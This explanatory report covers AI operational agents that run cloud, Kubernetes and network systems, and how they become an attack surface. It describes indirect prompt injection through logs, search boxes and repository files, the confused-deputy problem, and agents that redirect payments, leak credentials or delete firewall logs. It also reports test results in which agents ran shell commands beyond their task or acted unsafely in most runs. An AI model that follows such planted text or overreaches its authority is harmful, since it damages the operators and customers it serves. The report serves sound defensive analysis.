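# AI agents in cloud, network and enterprise operations as control plane and attack surface

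## Control planes, AI agents and threat models

An operational agent is an AI agent that helps run computer systems. It reads logs, queries internal databases, opens tickets for engineers and, where its owners allow it, changes the configuration of services and networks. Such agents hold some of the authority that used to belong to administrators and their scripts. They also read text that outsiders can write, because systems that serve the public record what users type into them. Understanding the security problems this combination creates requires a few ideas older than AI agents, starting with the difference between a system's data plane and its control plane.

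### Data plane, control plane, management plane

The terms come from routers, the devices that pass packets of data from one network to the next. The data plane, or forwarding plane, looks up each arriving packet's destination in a forwarding table and sends the packet out through the matching port. The control plane builds that table. It exchanges messages with other routers about which networks each of them can reach, computes a route to every destination and writes the results into the table. If a cable breaks, it computes the routes again. Engineers log in through the management plane to install new software, switch on a port or check for faults.

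*Software-Defined Networking (SDN)*, a terminology document from the Internet Research Task Force (Haleplidis, Pentikousis and colleagues, 2015), distinguishes the control plane from the management plane by what each mostly acts on. The control plane concerns how devices handle packets, and the management plane concerns the operation of the devices as a whole. The two overlap, since the management plane can also write forwarding rules, though it does so rarely and in bulk.

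Cloud providers usually distinguish only two planes. The Amazon Web Services (AWS) documentation page *Control planes and data planes* assigns to the control plane every interface that creates, describes, updates, deletes or lists a resource. When a customer requests a new virtual server through one of these interfaces, the control plane finds a physical machine with room, allocates a network interface, prepares a disk, generates credentials and adds firewall rules. Once the server is running, the pages it sends to visitors and the data it writes to its disk belong to the data plane. A request to describe a message queue is also a control-plane action, even though it changes nothing. From here on, "control plane" has this broad cloud sense, which includes management.

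AWS's *Static stability* explains that existing resources stay available, and can even reboot, while the control plane is impaired. An attacker who knocks out a control plane therefore does limited harm, but one who can send it valid commands can delete a running server.

### Why attackers want the control plane

Microsoft's *Storm-0501's evolving techniques lead to cloud-based ransomware* (2025) describes a criminal group doing roughly that to a large company with several subsidiaries. The group already controlled part of the company's own network. It tried to sign in to the cloud as several privileged users but failed because the sign-in rules required more than a password. It then found a non-human account that held the highest administrator role and had no second factor registered. The attackers reset the account's password on the company's network, and routine synchronisation copied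 the new password to the cloud. They then registered their own second factor, searched for a machine that the sign-in rules would accept, and got in.

Most of the damage after that came through ordinary management operations of Azure, Microsoft's cloud. The attackers made themselves owners of all the company's subscriptions, opened its storage to the internet, copied the data out and began deleting the originals, snapshots and backups. Deletion locks stopped them in places, so they deleted many of the locks. Some data survived under policies that forbid overwriting. The attackers tried to encrypt that data and then deleted the key, but Azure keeps deleted keys recoverable for 90 days by default. Conventional ransomware has to run malicious software on one machine after another, whereas this group could destroy data using only an account with enough authority.

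Networks have the same weak point. NSA's *Exploitation of Cisco SD-WAN appliances* (2026) concerns software-defined wide area networks, which connect an organisation's sites under central controllers. Attackers used a flaw to bypass a controller's authentication, added a rogue device to the network and eventually gained full control of the system. The companion guide, ACSC's *Cisco SD-WAN Threat Hunt Guide* (2026), from Australia's national cyber security centre, traces the intrusions back to 2023, although investigators identified the flaw only in late 2025. According to WA SOC's *ACSC releases Cisco SD-WAN Threat Hunt Guide* (2026), a notice from Western Australia's security operations centre, the rogue device looked like a legitimate, temporary component and could perform trusted actions, which is one reason the intrusions are hard to spot.

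NSA's *Countering Chinese State-Sponsored Actors Compromise of Networks Worldwide* (2025) describes a separate campaign in which intruders edited the access-control lists of routers. On a router, such a list can specify which addresses may send traffic through, and the intruders added their own. They also used the credentials of automation software, such as tools that back up router configurations, to find and enter other devices. These credentials are worth stealing because the software needs to log in to many machines.

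None of these attacks depended on an AI agent. But an agent that helps run a cloud or network needs this kind of account, one that belongs to software and has administrative permissions.

### From model output to real effect

A language model cannot act on other systems by itself. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a function from a sequence of tokens (fragments of text) to probabilities for the next token, with no side effects. An agent combines a model with other parts, which ACSC's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) lists as external tools, external data sources, memory and planning workflows. Software called the harness connects these parts. It assembles the text that the model receives, finds any structured request for an action (a tool call) in the model's reply, and performs the action if its rules permit. It then adds the result to the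 model's context and runs the model again, repeating this loop until the task is done or something stops it.

Many agents use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting them to outside tools and data. For example, if the owner of a ticketing system provides an MCP server for it, any agent that supports the protocol can open tickets. Li and colleagues compare a tool call to a system call, the fixed interface through which an ordinary program requests a file or network connection from the operating system. They compare MCP servers to device drivers, which extend what a program can request.

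An imaginary online shop will serve as the example throughout. It runs on Kubernetes, software that runs applications across a group of machines, or cluster. As the Kubernetes documentation describes it, a cluster has worker nodes, which run the applications in units called Pods, and a control plane, which manages the state of the whole and exposes an API server for requests. The shop's catalogue, checkout and payment services run in Pods and send their logs to a central store. These logs are part of its telemetry, the logs, metrics and traces that a system records about its own behaviour. The shop's agent reads the logs and opens tickets for the engineers on call. It can also restart a service, roll it back to an earlier release, or reconfigure it, for instance by changing its memory limit or the address of the payment provider. (Real deployments differ a great deal in how much of this an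 agent may do without asking a person.)

Suppose the checkout service starts to fail and an engineer asks the agent to investigate. The harness gives the model the engineer's request and a list of tools. The model first produces a tool call requesting recent checkout logs, and the harness fetches them and adds them to the context. Based on the logs, the model produces a second call that names the restart tool and the checkout service. This call is only text until the harness acts on it. The harness checks the call against its own rules, which may require human approval, and then sends a request to the Kubernetes API server, either directly or through an MCP server.

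The request needs an identity. In Kubernetes that is normally a service account, which has its own permissions and is meant for software rather than people. According to Kubernetes' *Service Accounts*, every namespace (a subdivision of the cluster) starts with a default account that has next to no permissions. The shop's engineers therefore have to create an account for the agent, define a role that permits restarts and the other actions it needs, and bind the role to the account. If the harness runs in a Pod, Kubernetes gives the Pod a short-lived token for the account and replaces it automatically. Older versions supplied a token that never expired. Alternatively, the agent can use delegated authority, acting with permissions that the engineer passes to it.

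The API server first checks that the token has a valid signature, is within its validity period, was issued for this server, and refers to objects that still exist. A separate authorisation step then checks whether the account's role allows the request. If both succeed, the control plane records the change, the nodes replace the checkout Pods, and customers notice either an improvement or a short interruption. The model receives a report of success as more text.

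These checks verify the caller's identity and permissions, but not why the model requested a restart or who wrote the log text that led to the request.

The phrase "agent control plane" has a second meaning. IBM's *What is an agent control plane?* uses it for the software that deploys, monitors and governs an organisation's agents, while each agent works in the data plane below. IBM sells such software. In that sense, the shop's agent belongs to the data plane. The subject here is the agent's relationship to the Kubernetes control plane, where it is a client that can change how the shop runs. Agent management software is relevant here because attackers can target it and because it is one place to put an enforcement gateway, a component outside the agent that holds the credentials and decides whether to carry out each request.

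### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

Prompt injection means placing text where a model will read it, so that the model treats it as an instruction. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate hides a sentence in the CV telling the model to approve it for interview. This is called indirect prompt injection because the candidate has no access to the system beyond submitting a document. In the shop, an attacker could do the same with a search term or a delivery note that a service copies into its log.

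The name "prompt injection" suggests a comparison with SQL injection, an old attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the user's text to the database separately, so that the database never executes the text. David C argues that language models have no such separation, because inside the model there is only a sequence of tokens and a prediction of the next one. Training a model to favour its operator's instructions, or marking outside text as data, makes attacks less likely to succeed but does not create a boundary between instructions and data. He proposes thinking of the model as a confused deputy instead.

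That idea comes from an episode at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Norm Hardy described it about eleven years later in *The Confused Deputy* (1988), calling it a "nearly true story". Tymshare's customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code, and name a file to receive optional debugging output. The company also wanted statistics on which language features people used, so it gave the compiler permission to write in the system directory that held the statistics file. The billing records were in the same directory. A customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it as the destination for the debugging output. The operating system found that the compiler had permission to write there and let it overwrite the billing records.

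Hardy argues that no line of the compiler was faulty when it was written. The code for the debugging output became wrong later, when Tymshare gave the compiler its extra permission. The compiler then had authority from both the customer who ran it and the company that installed it, with no way to specify which to use when opening a file. Filtering file names would not have helped much, because customers had good reasons to name files in other directories and the billing file was not the only sensitive one. Tymshare added a way for a program to switch between its two authorities, but soon found that some applications needed more than two.

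Access-control lists do not solve the problem either, because the compiler did have permission to write to that directory. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are unforgeable references that both identify a file and authorise the holder to use it. The compiler would hold one capability for the statistics file and receive another from the customer for the debugging output. A customer with no right to the billing file would have no capability for that file to pass on. Hardy's company, Key Logic, had an operating system built on capabilities, so he was not neutral about the remedy, but his diagnosis of the problem does not depend on it.

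A confused deputy is a program that misuses its legitimate authority because someone without that authority has induced it to. The shop's agent is one if a stranger's text in a log leads it to restart a service. The agent is harder to fix than Hardy's compiler. The compiler wrote its two files for separate purposes, and a programmer could in principle attach the right authority to each. In the agent's context, the engineer's request and the stranger's text arrive in one stream, and the model's next tool call may depend on both. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" for this reason. He advises designers to focus on fixed limits on what the system can do, and to assume that a successful injection is as bad as giving the attacker the agent's tools.

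### What a threat model records

A threat model is a structured account of what could go wrong in a system and who could cause it. It records assets, attackers, entry points, trust boundaries and assumptions.

Assets are whatever the owner wants to protect. For the shop, these include customers' data, the flow of payments, the ability to keep trading, and now the agent's service account. A threat model should describe attackers by what they can do, because a visitor who can only type into the search box poses a different threat from a supplier whose code runs inside the checkout service. Entry points are the places where an attacker's input gets in, such as the search box, the support form or a software update. A trust boundary lies wherever data or requests pass between parts of the system that deserve different degrees of trust, and checks belong there. The API server checks the agent's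 token at one such boundary.

To fill in these entries for an agent, the shop has to know the agent's reach, meaning everything it can read or affect, directly or through other systems that its actions trigger. For example, the agent can send payments to a different address by changing a configuration, even if it has no access to the payment provider.

The assumptions in a threat model tend to go unwritten. Li and colleagues point to one in the coding agents they examined, which write and run software on a developer's machine. Operating system designers assume that any running program may be hostile, but these agents are built as if the language model will cooperate, and by default they run its output with the developer's full authority. Giving an operational agent a narrow service account limits its authority but doesn't address the assumption that the model will cooperate. If the shop's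 engineers drop that assumption, their list of attackers grows to include everyone who can get text into the logs.

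## What operational agents can read, propose and change

What an attacker gains by getting text into the shop's logs depends on what the shop's agent is allowed to do. The attacker can mislead an engineer if the agent only summarises alerts, but can redirect customers' payments if it applies configuration changes. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on agents that run networks (NetOps) and IT systems (AIOps), and ranks these agents by how much authority they have.

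### The autonomy ladder

They define each rung of the ladder as

$$A_k = (T_k^{\text{read}},\ T_k^{\text{write}},\ G_k)$$

Here *k* is the rung number. $T_k^{\text{read}}$ is the set of tools that only query or retrieve, and $T_k^{\text{write}}$ is the set of tools that can write. $G_k$ is the set of gates, which are checks that the agent cannot bypass. A gate might be a policy check, a person's approval, or a rule that a change must reach a small part of the system first. It might also test an invariant, a property that has to stay true, such as "only the checkout service can reach the payment service".

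The formula does not include the language model, so two agents built on the same model can be on different rungs, and switching to a better model does not move an agent to a higher one.

Bilal and colleagues also divide write tools into those that propose a change and those that execute one, so an agent can draft a change without being able to apply it. The earlier example of the failing checkout service shows how authority builds up.

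At the first level, the shop's agent is a read-only copilot. It summarises the night's alerts, finds the relevant page of the engineers' instructions and suggests a log query for an engineer to run. Even read-only access has controls, such as removing sensitive data from what the model receives.

On the second rung, the agent is an analyst that runs the queries itself. It compares the service's memory use before and after the latest release, considers several explanations and reports that checkout is running out of memory. According to Bilal and colleagues, the main danger is that the agent produces a coherent story only loosely connected to the system. They want it to cite tool output, look for contrary evidence and hand over to a person if it remains uncertain. The agent may also draft a ticket for the engineers on call. If it files the ticket itself, it is writing to the ticketing system,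 though not yet to the shop's services.

The third rung is the planner-executor, which drafts an exact change, such as a higher memory limit for checkout. An engineer reviews the draft along with the supporting evidence, the checks it has passed, a gradual rollout plan and the conditions for undoing the change. After approval, the agent applies the change with a small set of permitted tools.

On the fourth rung, the closed-loop controller, the agent watches the service continuously and raises the limit without anyone approving each change, up to a maximum the engineers have set. People audit its record only from time to time, so a mistaken diagnosis can affect customers before anyone has read it.

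### Cloud reliability agents

The large cloud providers sell agents for site reliability engineering (SRE), the work of keeping services running. One is AWS Ops Agent, which AWS renamed from DevOps Agent and announced as generally available at its 2026 re:Invent conference, according to MarketBeat's *Amazon.com Unveils AI Agent Database Tools and Ops Agent at AWS re:Invent* (2026).

The agent reads telemetry, source code, deployment records and tickets from the systems that a customer connects. Since August 2026, customers have been able to give it any permission in AWS's general read-only policy, and permission to decrypt data, according to AWS's *What's new*. In November, AWS added a way to connect all of an organisation's accounts at once, according to its *Document history*. An agent can therefore have very broad read access before it has permission to change anything.

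Until August, the agent's tools could not alter a customer's resources, except by opening tickets and support cases. AWS listed this limit first among its safeguards against prompt injection. On 25 August, AWS introduced "directed actions", operations that a person explicitly asks the agent to perform. Read-only actions are on by default, but customers must switch on actions that create or modify resources. Doing so removes that safeguard and leaves them relying on others.

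Takayama tried the feature within days of its release (*I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations (agent actions)*, 2026). Enabling it required registering a role for the agent to use when making changes and switching on a separate setting. AWS's ready-made policy for the role, *AIDevOpsAgentActionsPolicy* (2026), allows every operation on every resource outside nine services, most of which manage identities, accounts or organisations.

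The agent never holds all of that authority at once. According to the AWS guide that Takayama quotes, each approval produces temporary credentials that cover only the approved operation and resources. The credentials can include only operations on a list that AWS maintains. The agent refuses to delete resources even if the operator approves, and it refuses to pass a role to another service because that could indirectly expand its access.

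Takayama first broke a demonstration system by removing the firewall rule that let an application reach its database. The agent investigated and produced a plan to restore the rule, but could not carry it out because AWS's list did not include the operation, even though the role allowed it. In a second test, the fault was a missing network route. The agent asked for approval, Takayama gave it, and the agent added the route, after which the application recovered. With a role this broad, AWS's list and the judgement of whoever approves the agent's requests are the limits on the agent in practice.

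This puts the product on the third rung, and AWS has kept adding capabilities at that level. Since 2 December, its documentation has described plans that the agent runs one stage at a time, with a way to roll changes back.

Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent begins with no permissions, and the customer must assign it resource groups, which are collections of related cloud resources. At the "Privileged" level, it also receives contributor roles that match the types of resource in those groups. Microsoft's *Tool access policies* lists tools that can run shell commands, Python scripts and write operations on Kubernetes clusters. Customers can also connect the agent to AWS and Google Cloud, where connections start with read access.

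Like AWS, Microsoft blocks deletion. According to its *Execute mitigations*, it also blocks all commands to Key Vault, which stores passwords and encryption keys. These limits are sensible, but an attacker can also steal data by changing storage settings, as the Storm-0501 group did.

The agent's run mode determines whether it needs approval before acting. In Review mode, it proposes an action, such as restarting an application, and waits for a decision. Only administrators can approve the action, according to Microsoft's *User Roles and Permissions*. In Autonomous mode, it acts without approval and then reports what it did.

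Microsoft's documentation is inconsistent about which mode is the default. The June 2026 version of *Run modes* calls Review the default, but its settings table lists Autonomous as the default for incident response plans, which tell the agent how to handle an alert. The table in a March version listed Review. The March version also described the agent-wide setting as a limit that no individual plan could exceed, while the June version describes it as a fallback for plans without their own setting. An owner who wants approval before each change should set the mode explicitly.

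Even in Review mode, the approval button appears only for operations on Azure infrastructure. Microsoft says that the agent can send an email, post to a Teams channel or query an outside data source without approval. Customers can restrict these actions with policies, or with hooks, which run a check before or after a tool call. But Microsoft warns that if an administrator's hook returns "allow", it overrides every policy, including one that forbids the tool everywhere. An administrator's mistake in a hook may therefore override a rule that the agent itself cannot bypass.

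Microsoft recommends Review for production incidents. It also advises customers to watch the agent's proposals for two to four weeks, then switch the kinds of proposal they consistently approve to Autonomous. Customers who follow this advice move their agents from the third rung towards the fourth, one kind of task at a time.

### Networks and service desks

The missing route in Takayama's test was a network fault, so a general cloud agent already does some network operations work. In December AWS added a preview of a separate networking agent, to which Ops Agent passes network questions during an investigation.

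The research systems in the survey go further into network management. Bilal and colleagues describe Confucius, a multi-agent system with evidence from production use. It represents a management job as a graph of steps, connects the agents to existing network tools and validates critical operations. OFCnetLLM is an early prototype that monitored a conference's network. The survey found that the language model was unreliable at writing router configurations by itself. Correct results came from adding a verifier, which checks the draft, and a loop that sends errors back for repair.

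An agent needs little authority to read a service-desk ticket and update its status. In November AWS expanded what its agent can do on request in ServiceNow and PagerDuty, which companies use to manage tickets and on-call alerts. Resetting an employee's account is a much bigger step, as the password reset in the Storm-0501 attack showed. AWS leaves its main identity services out of the ready-made role for its agent, so a company that wants an agent to manage identities there has to grant that authority separately. An approver who sees only "reset this password" cannot tell whether the request came from the account's owner.

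### Figures on use

Most of the available numbers come from the companies that sell these agents, and they measure performance rather than adoption. *Reimagining AI Ops with Azure SRE Agent* (vyomnagrani, 2025), a post on Microsoft's blog, puts the time saved across Microsoft's own product teams at more than 20,000 engineering hours. AWS says that customers and partners who used its agent in preview reported resolving incidents up to 75% faster, which is a best case. Western Governors University, one of the customers AWS cites, resolved a single disruption in 28 minutes, compared with an estimated two hours without the agent.

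A survey by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, is more independent but less specific. According to ITPro's *Trust and security top of mind* (2026), 76% of the organisations SANS surveyed reported sharp growth in non-human identities. These include the service accounts of ordinary software, so the figure does not measure how many organisations run operational agents.

Some evidence suggests that human approval remains common. According to Inside IT's *AWS will KI-Agenten von der Leine lassen*, AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, said in December that many companies still have people supervise their agents and approve each action. Garman was introducing a product meant to reduce the need for this, so he had a reason to stress how common it is. But Delta Air Lines' chief architect also said that the airline's agents work under human supervision, according to MarketBeat.

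### How well researchers have tested each rung

Bilal and colleagues asked whether the safeguards around operational agents, and the evidence for those safeguards, keep pace with the agents' authority. They searched 16 groups of databases, publishers and standards bodies for work up to 28 August 2026 and found 4,886 records. After removing duplicates and screening titles and abstracts, they assessed 585 full texts and based their analysis on 185 of the records they kept.

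Only 28 of the 185 sources tested a language model on a network or IT operations task. The others cover established tools such as network verifiers, agents in other fields, and standards. Bilal and colleagues are cautious about drawing conclusions from such work. A good network verifier is a reason to check an agent's actions before they take effect, but it doesn't show that any agent has worked safely under such checks.

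Of the 28 studies, 13 evaluated an agent within an operational workflow. One agent was a read-only copilot, seven were analysts and five were planner-executors. None was a closed-loop controller with broad authority and independent checks. Six of the eight systems that only read had evidence from production. Of the five that could write, one had such evidence and four ran in testbeds or similar controlled settings. None of the 13 studies followed a change from proposal through independent verification and execution to rollback.

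The survey therefore mainly concludes that the evidence is fairly strong for agents that diagnose problems and much weaker for agents that change systems. Thirteen is a small number, and the review has weaknesses that its authors acknowledge. They did not register a protocol in advance or have two people independently screen and code each record. They also note that some companies describe their agents only in product documents or not at all. AWS and Microsoft may well have tested their write features in private. Still, the gap in the published work is wide enough that a few missed papers would be unlikely to close it, and both companies already sell agents on the rungs with little published testing.

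Benchmarks are mainly useful for assessing agents at the lower levels of authority. AIOpsLab and OpenRCA, both discussed in the survey, test agents on operational tasks under controlled conditions. OpenRCA, as its name suggests, concerns root-cause analysis, which is the analyst's job. A score on either benchmark measures the whole system, including its prompts, retrieval and tools, unless the experiment isolates the model's contribution. A high score does not establish that an agent is ready for authority over a production system.

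Bilal and colleagues propose scoring the agent's evidence trace as well as its answer. They write the trace as $E = ((\tau_1, y_1), \dots, (\tau_n, y_n))$, where each $\tau_i$ is a tool call and $y_i$ is its result. If the shop's agent blamed a memory shortage after one irrelevant query, it could be right about the cause and still score badly on the trace.

For agents that can write, they add a limit on risk:

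$$\Pr(V(a, E) = 1) \le \varepsilon$$

$V$ equals 1 if the proposed change $a$ would break a policy or an invariant, and $\varepsilon$ is the highest probability of this that the owner will accept. The model cannot supply the probability of a violation, so testers have to estimate it by running the agent on a stated set of incidents, with an independent check to identify violations. The shop could do this for memory limits by replaying old incidents in a test cluster. For changes to the payment provider's address, it would have to include incidents in which someone had planted false text in the logs.

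## How agents change a threat model

Giving an agent some control over the shop's systems changes who could attack the shop and what they would need to do it.

### From writing text to using privileges

Public systems commonly contain text written by outsiders. When a visitor types into the shop's search box, the catalogue service copies the search term into its log. The agent later reads the log while working on an engineer's request, and the harness carries out the model's next tool call with the agent's service account. If the model treats the search term as an instruction, a visitor with access only to the search box has used an administrator's privileges.

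The person behind the search-box attack has not stolen the agent's token or run any code on the shop's machines. The Storm-0501 attackers, by contrast, had to take over an administrator's account before they could delete anything in Azure. The research organisation MITRE, which maintains the ATLAS catalogue of attacks on AI systems, defines the "execution" stage of an attack as getting adversary-controlled code to run on a local or remote system, but the only code that runs in the search-box attack is the shop's own.

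The attack's success depends largely on the model, which may ignore the planted text. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (Goel, 2026) describes a small experiment with an agent built on GPT-5.1, now an old model. The agent behaved unsafely in nine of ten runs when files in a code repository contained planted instructions. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) summarises tests of 27 models. Some attempted the forbidden action every time, and at least one never did. A shop with a good model may resist most attempts, but an attacker can use a search box for free and keep rewording the text until something works.

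### Assumptions that no longer hold

Before agents, security teams could treat logs and tickets as inert. Barring flaws in the logging software itself, a strange entry could confuse an engineer but could not restart a service, so teams had little reason to control who could write to a log as carefully as who could log in to a server. If an agent with access to the control plane reads the log, an attacker can try to influence the agent's actions by typing instructions into a search box whose queries are logged.

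A second assumption is that a caller with valid credentials has a legitimate purpose. *SoK* (Shi, Du et al., 2025), a survey of research on agent security, reports that security designers have often treated authorisation as a proxy for trust, expecting a program to behave predictably once it had proved its identity and received its permissions. That was mostly reasonable when developers had fixed the program's logic in advance. An agent, however, can present the same valid token for a restart that the engineer wanted and for one that a stranger's text prompted. The survey gives the example of permission to read email, which an agent could use to summarise meeting notes or to extract password reset links.

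They also offer a proof that no tool can determine in advance whether an arbitrary agent will stay within its permissions. The proof uses an agent instructed to simulate some program and, if that program ever stops, to carry out a forbidden deletion. A tool that could always tell whether such an agent was safe could also tell whether any program will eventually stop, which computer scientists have known since the 1930s is impossible. The result is less damaging than it sounds, because the same reasoning applies to ordinary software and a permission system can refuse a deletion without predicting it. An agent differs from ordinary software in that a stranger can influence its logic after deployment.

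Service accounts also used to have predictable jobs. Infosecurity Magazine's *Agentic AI’s Next Breach Will Start in the API Path* says a service account "runs a known workflow". If a backup script reads the same databases every night, a monitoring system can flag anything else the script does. The shop's agent might restart checkout today and read the payment service's logs tomorrow, both for good reasons, so an unusual request from the agent is much weaker evidence of an attack than one from the script.

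Checking permissions once and reusing the answer was also tolerable when jobs were predictable. ACSC warns that if a system checks an agent's permissions only at startup, an attacker can exploit an outdated "allow" decision. In its example, an agent that sorts support tickets relies on cached decisions after an attacker compromises an outside scheduling component. The agent can then call account-management functions that should require a new check each time, and the attacker moves on to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds.

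Finally, permissions that are safe separately can be unsafe together, but security reviewers often approve them one at a time. Suppose the shop's agent can read customers' details in the checkout logs, which it needs to diagnose failed orders. It can also write tickets, some of which an outside contractor can read. Each permission is reasonable by itself, but planted text could lead the agent to copy customers' details into a ticket the contractor can read.

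Goel describes a development agent that runs in a restricted environment but can start deployment workflows that have production credentials. Permission to start a workflow therefore gives the agent far more power than it appears to. In a related test where a pipeline script could send secrets out, the agent behaved unsafely in all ten runs without safeguards.

### The confused deputy as a formal condition

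Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, express Hardy's confused deputy in terms of permissions. They call anything that produces information a source, including users, files, databases and the agent itself. The set $R$ contains the permitted pairs of sources, so $(s_1, s_2) \in R$ means that $s_1$ may access or influence $s_2$. A confused deputy attack occurs when an agent accesses a target at a user's request and

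$$(s_{\text{user}}, s_{\text{target}}) \notin R \quad \text{but} \quad (s_{\text{agent}}, s_{\text{target}}) \in R$$

In one example, a logged-in employee asks an agent to show everyone's salary. The employee has no permission to access the human resources database, but the agent does because it performs administrative tasks there. If the agent runs the query with its own permission, the employee obtains data they could not have retrieved directly. Many agents have more access than the people who use them. This mismatch is often harmless, but it becomes a breach when the agent uses its extra access on the user's behalf.

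ACSC describes a similar case in IT operations. An agent that installs security patches has broad write access to the company's devices. A malicious insider outside the privileged IT group asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, deleting evidence that the insider had no permission to alter.

Both of these users are insiders, whereas the visitor who types into the shop's search box has no account at all. Siu and colleagues cover outsiders with a separate definition of indirect prompt injection, which has two conditions. The agent must follow an instruction from an unauthenticated source, and the resulting action must not serve the user's task. (Hardy's broader idea of a confused deputy covers both the insider and the outsider.)

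They include the second condition because agents often have to act on outside text. If someone asks an agent to follow a recipe from a website, the instruction "bake at 350°F" comes from a stranger, but following it is what the person wants. Similarly, a log entry about a memory shortage can be a good reason for the shop's agent to propose a higher limit.

One of Siu and colleagues' own examples shows a gap in this condition. A cooking assistant ordering ingredients finds text on a recipe site telling it to use a particular payment method. They count this as a violation even though paying for the ingredients serves the user's task, because only the user should choose how to pay. Yet under their formula, following an instruction from an unauthenticated source is secure whenever the action serves the task, so the payment would count as secure.

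The shop could face the same problem. Suppose an engineer asks the agent to fix failing payments, and an attacker has planted a false log entry about the payment provider moving to a new address. Changing the address would look like the repair the engineer asked for. To catch this, the shop has to check who is allowed to choose the address as well as whether the change fits the task.

### Where authority came from and where text came from

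*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by separating two graphs that are easy to confuse. The paper reviews 89 sources on how agents obtain and use permission to act.

The delegation graph records who holds authority and who passed it to whom. In the shop, the engineers have authority over the cluster and pass some of it to the agent through the role they define. If the agent starts sub-agents, it can pass authority on to them. In a well-designed system, a sub-agent never has more authority than the agent that started it.

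The provenance graph records where content came from and where it can go. A search term passes from the visitor to the catalogue service, then to the log store and into the agent's context, where it may influence a tool call.

The shop's log store belongs to both graphs because it is a target of authority, which the agent needs permission to query, and also a source of text from strangers. Surapani and colleagues say this double role makes tools and data stores the focus of the prompt injection problem. They describe prompt injection as a way around authorisation, in which outside content causes the agent to act with the authority of the person it works for.

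They propose checking both graphs at every tool call. The delegation graph shows whether the agent may change the payment address, and the provenance graph shows whether the text that prompted the change was allowed to trigger it. The Kubernetes checks described earlier use only the kind of information in the delegation graph.

The provenance graph is much harder to build. A harness can record all the text that enters the context, but it cannot easily identify which text led to a particular call, because the model produces the call from the whole context. Siu and colleagues assume an ideal function that identifies the responsible inputs, and they acknowledge that real systems can only approximate it. The shop could use a cruder rule and refuse any change after the agent has read outside text. That would stop many attacks but also most of the agent's useful work, since it reads logs before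 nearly everything it does.

### What agent frameworks check by default

Developers often build agents with ready-made software libraries. Mellafe Zuvic audited the public code of three of them to find out whether anything in them checks the specific values in a tool call, such as the account or the amount, before the call takes effect. The three were LangChain (with its companion LangGraph), LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to a payment service.

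LangChain, LlamaIndex and Stripe's toolkit all limit which tools a model can call, but none checks by default whether the values the model supplies are authorised. LangChain looks up the tool by name and runs it with the model's input, usually after checking the input's format. Human approval is required only if a developer adds that step. LlamaIndex works in much the same way. If the model names a tool that does not exist, LlamaIndex returns an error to the model but does not raise a security alert. Stripe's toolkit can restrict which actions are available and what its access key permits. Within those limits, it forwards the amount, the customer and other details as the model wrote them.

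Mellafe Zuvic then demonstrated the consequence in LangChain, using a simulated merchant's account. The test fixed the model's output as a request to send the merchant's payouts to an attacker's account, and LangChain made the change. A separate checking program that Mellafe Zuvic wrote refused the identical request because the new account was not on the operator's list. A companion test found the same gap in LlamaIndex.

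Because the model's output was fixed, the demonstration tests the library and doesn't show how often a real model would make such a request. For that, Mellafe Zuvic cites the tests of 27 models. Twelve cheaper models attempted unauthorised calls in 60% of trials on average, compared with 19% for fifteen flagship models. In separate tests, Mistral Large attempted the action in about 3% of trials when the planted text simply demanded it, but in 46% when the text presented it as necessary for the user's task. The false notice about the shop's payment provider also presents the action as necessary.

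These percentages are somewhat tentative because one author wrote the single-turn scenarios and also designed the checking program. The finding about the libraries is more reliable because anyone can inspect the same versions of the code. Mellafe Zuvic does not call this a conventional vulnerability, because the libraries leave these checks to whoever builds the agent. The audit did not cover Stripe's remote server, which may have its own checks.

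Commercial products can be stricter. AWS Ops Agent, for example, uses per-approval credentials. But if the shop's developers build an agent with one of these libraries, give it a tool for changing configurations and add no checks of their own, the model alone determines the payment address.

### How much of this is new?

Some writers argue that agents mostly inherit old weaknesses. Cosgrove (2026) makes this claim in the title of a TechRadar opinion piece, *AI agents don’t create new risk. They inherit it*. An Infosecurity Magazine article compares agents with forgotten access keys and service accounts with too many permissions. Research by Goel, who works at Microsoft, attributes many of the risks to excessive permissions and inherited credentials rather than new kinds of vulnerability.

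In one ACSC scenario, an organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews the permissions only when it first deploys the agent. An attacker who compromises a minor tool connected to the agent can then change contracts and approve payments. Most of this scenario would still work if the agent were an ordinary automation script. Goel's experiment shows that excessive access can cause trouble even without planted instructions. In four of ten runs, the agent ran shell commands for a task that needed only tools for reading and writing files. Removing permissions that an agent doesn't need limits the harm from its own mistakes as well as from attackers.

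Even if the shop removes every unnecessary permission, the agent still needs to restart checkout and change its configuration to do its job, and an attacker can exploit those permissions through planted text. Goel describes a coding agent that needs to run shell commands for its ordinary work. Instructions hidden in a repository's documentation lead it to run commands that send its credentials to an attacker. Removing shell access would block this attack, but the agent could no longer do its ordinary work.

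The objection also leaves out that more people may be able to exploit an agent's permissions than a script's. An attacker normally has to steal a backup script's credentials or alter its code to misuse its excess access, but can sometimes redirect an agent just by adding a sentence to a file it reads.

Even this has precedents. Hardy's customer overwrote the billing records by supplying a file name, and criminals have long talked help desks into resetting passwords. Surapani and colleagues concede that none of the security principles they apply to agents is new, but they argue that the change comes from a combination of factors, including a planner with probabilistic output and outside content that influences its decisions. That seems right, because a database never needs to execute a user's text, whereas an operational agent is useful because it decides what to do based on text. The objection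 is good advice about where to start, but if the shop concludes that its old threat model is enough, it will leave out most of the possible attackers.

### Threat lists and official guidance

OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of common software flaws, published a Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025. OWASP (2025) presents it as a starting point for people who build or defend agents.

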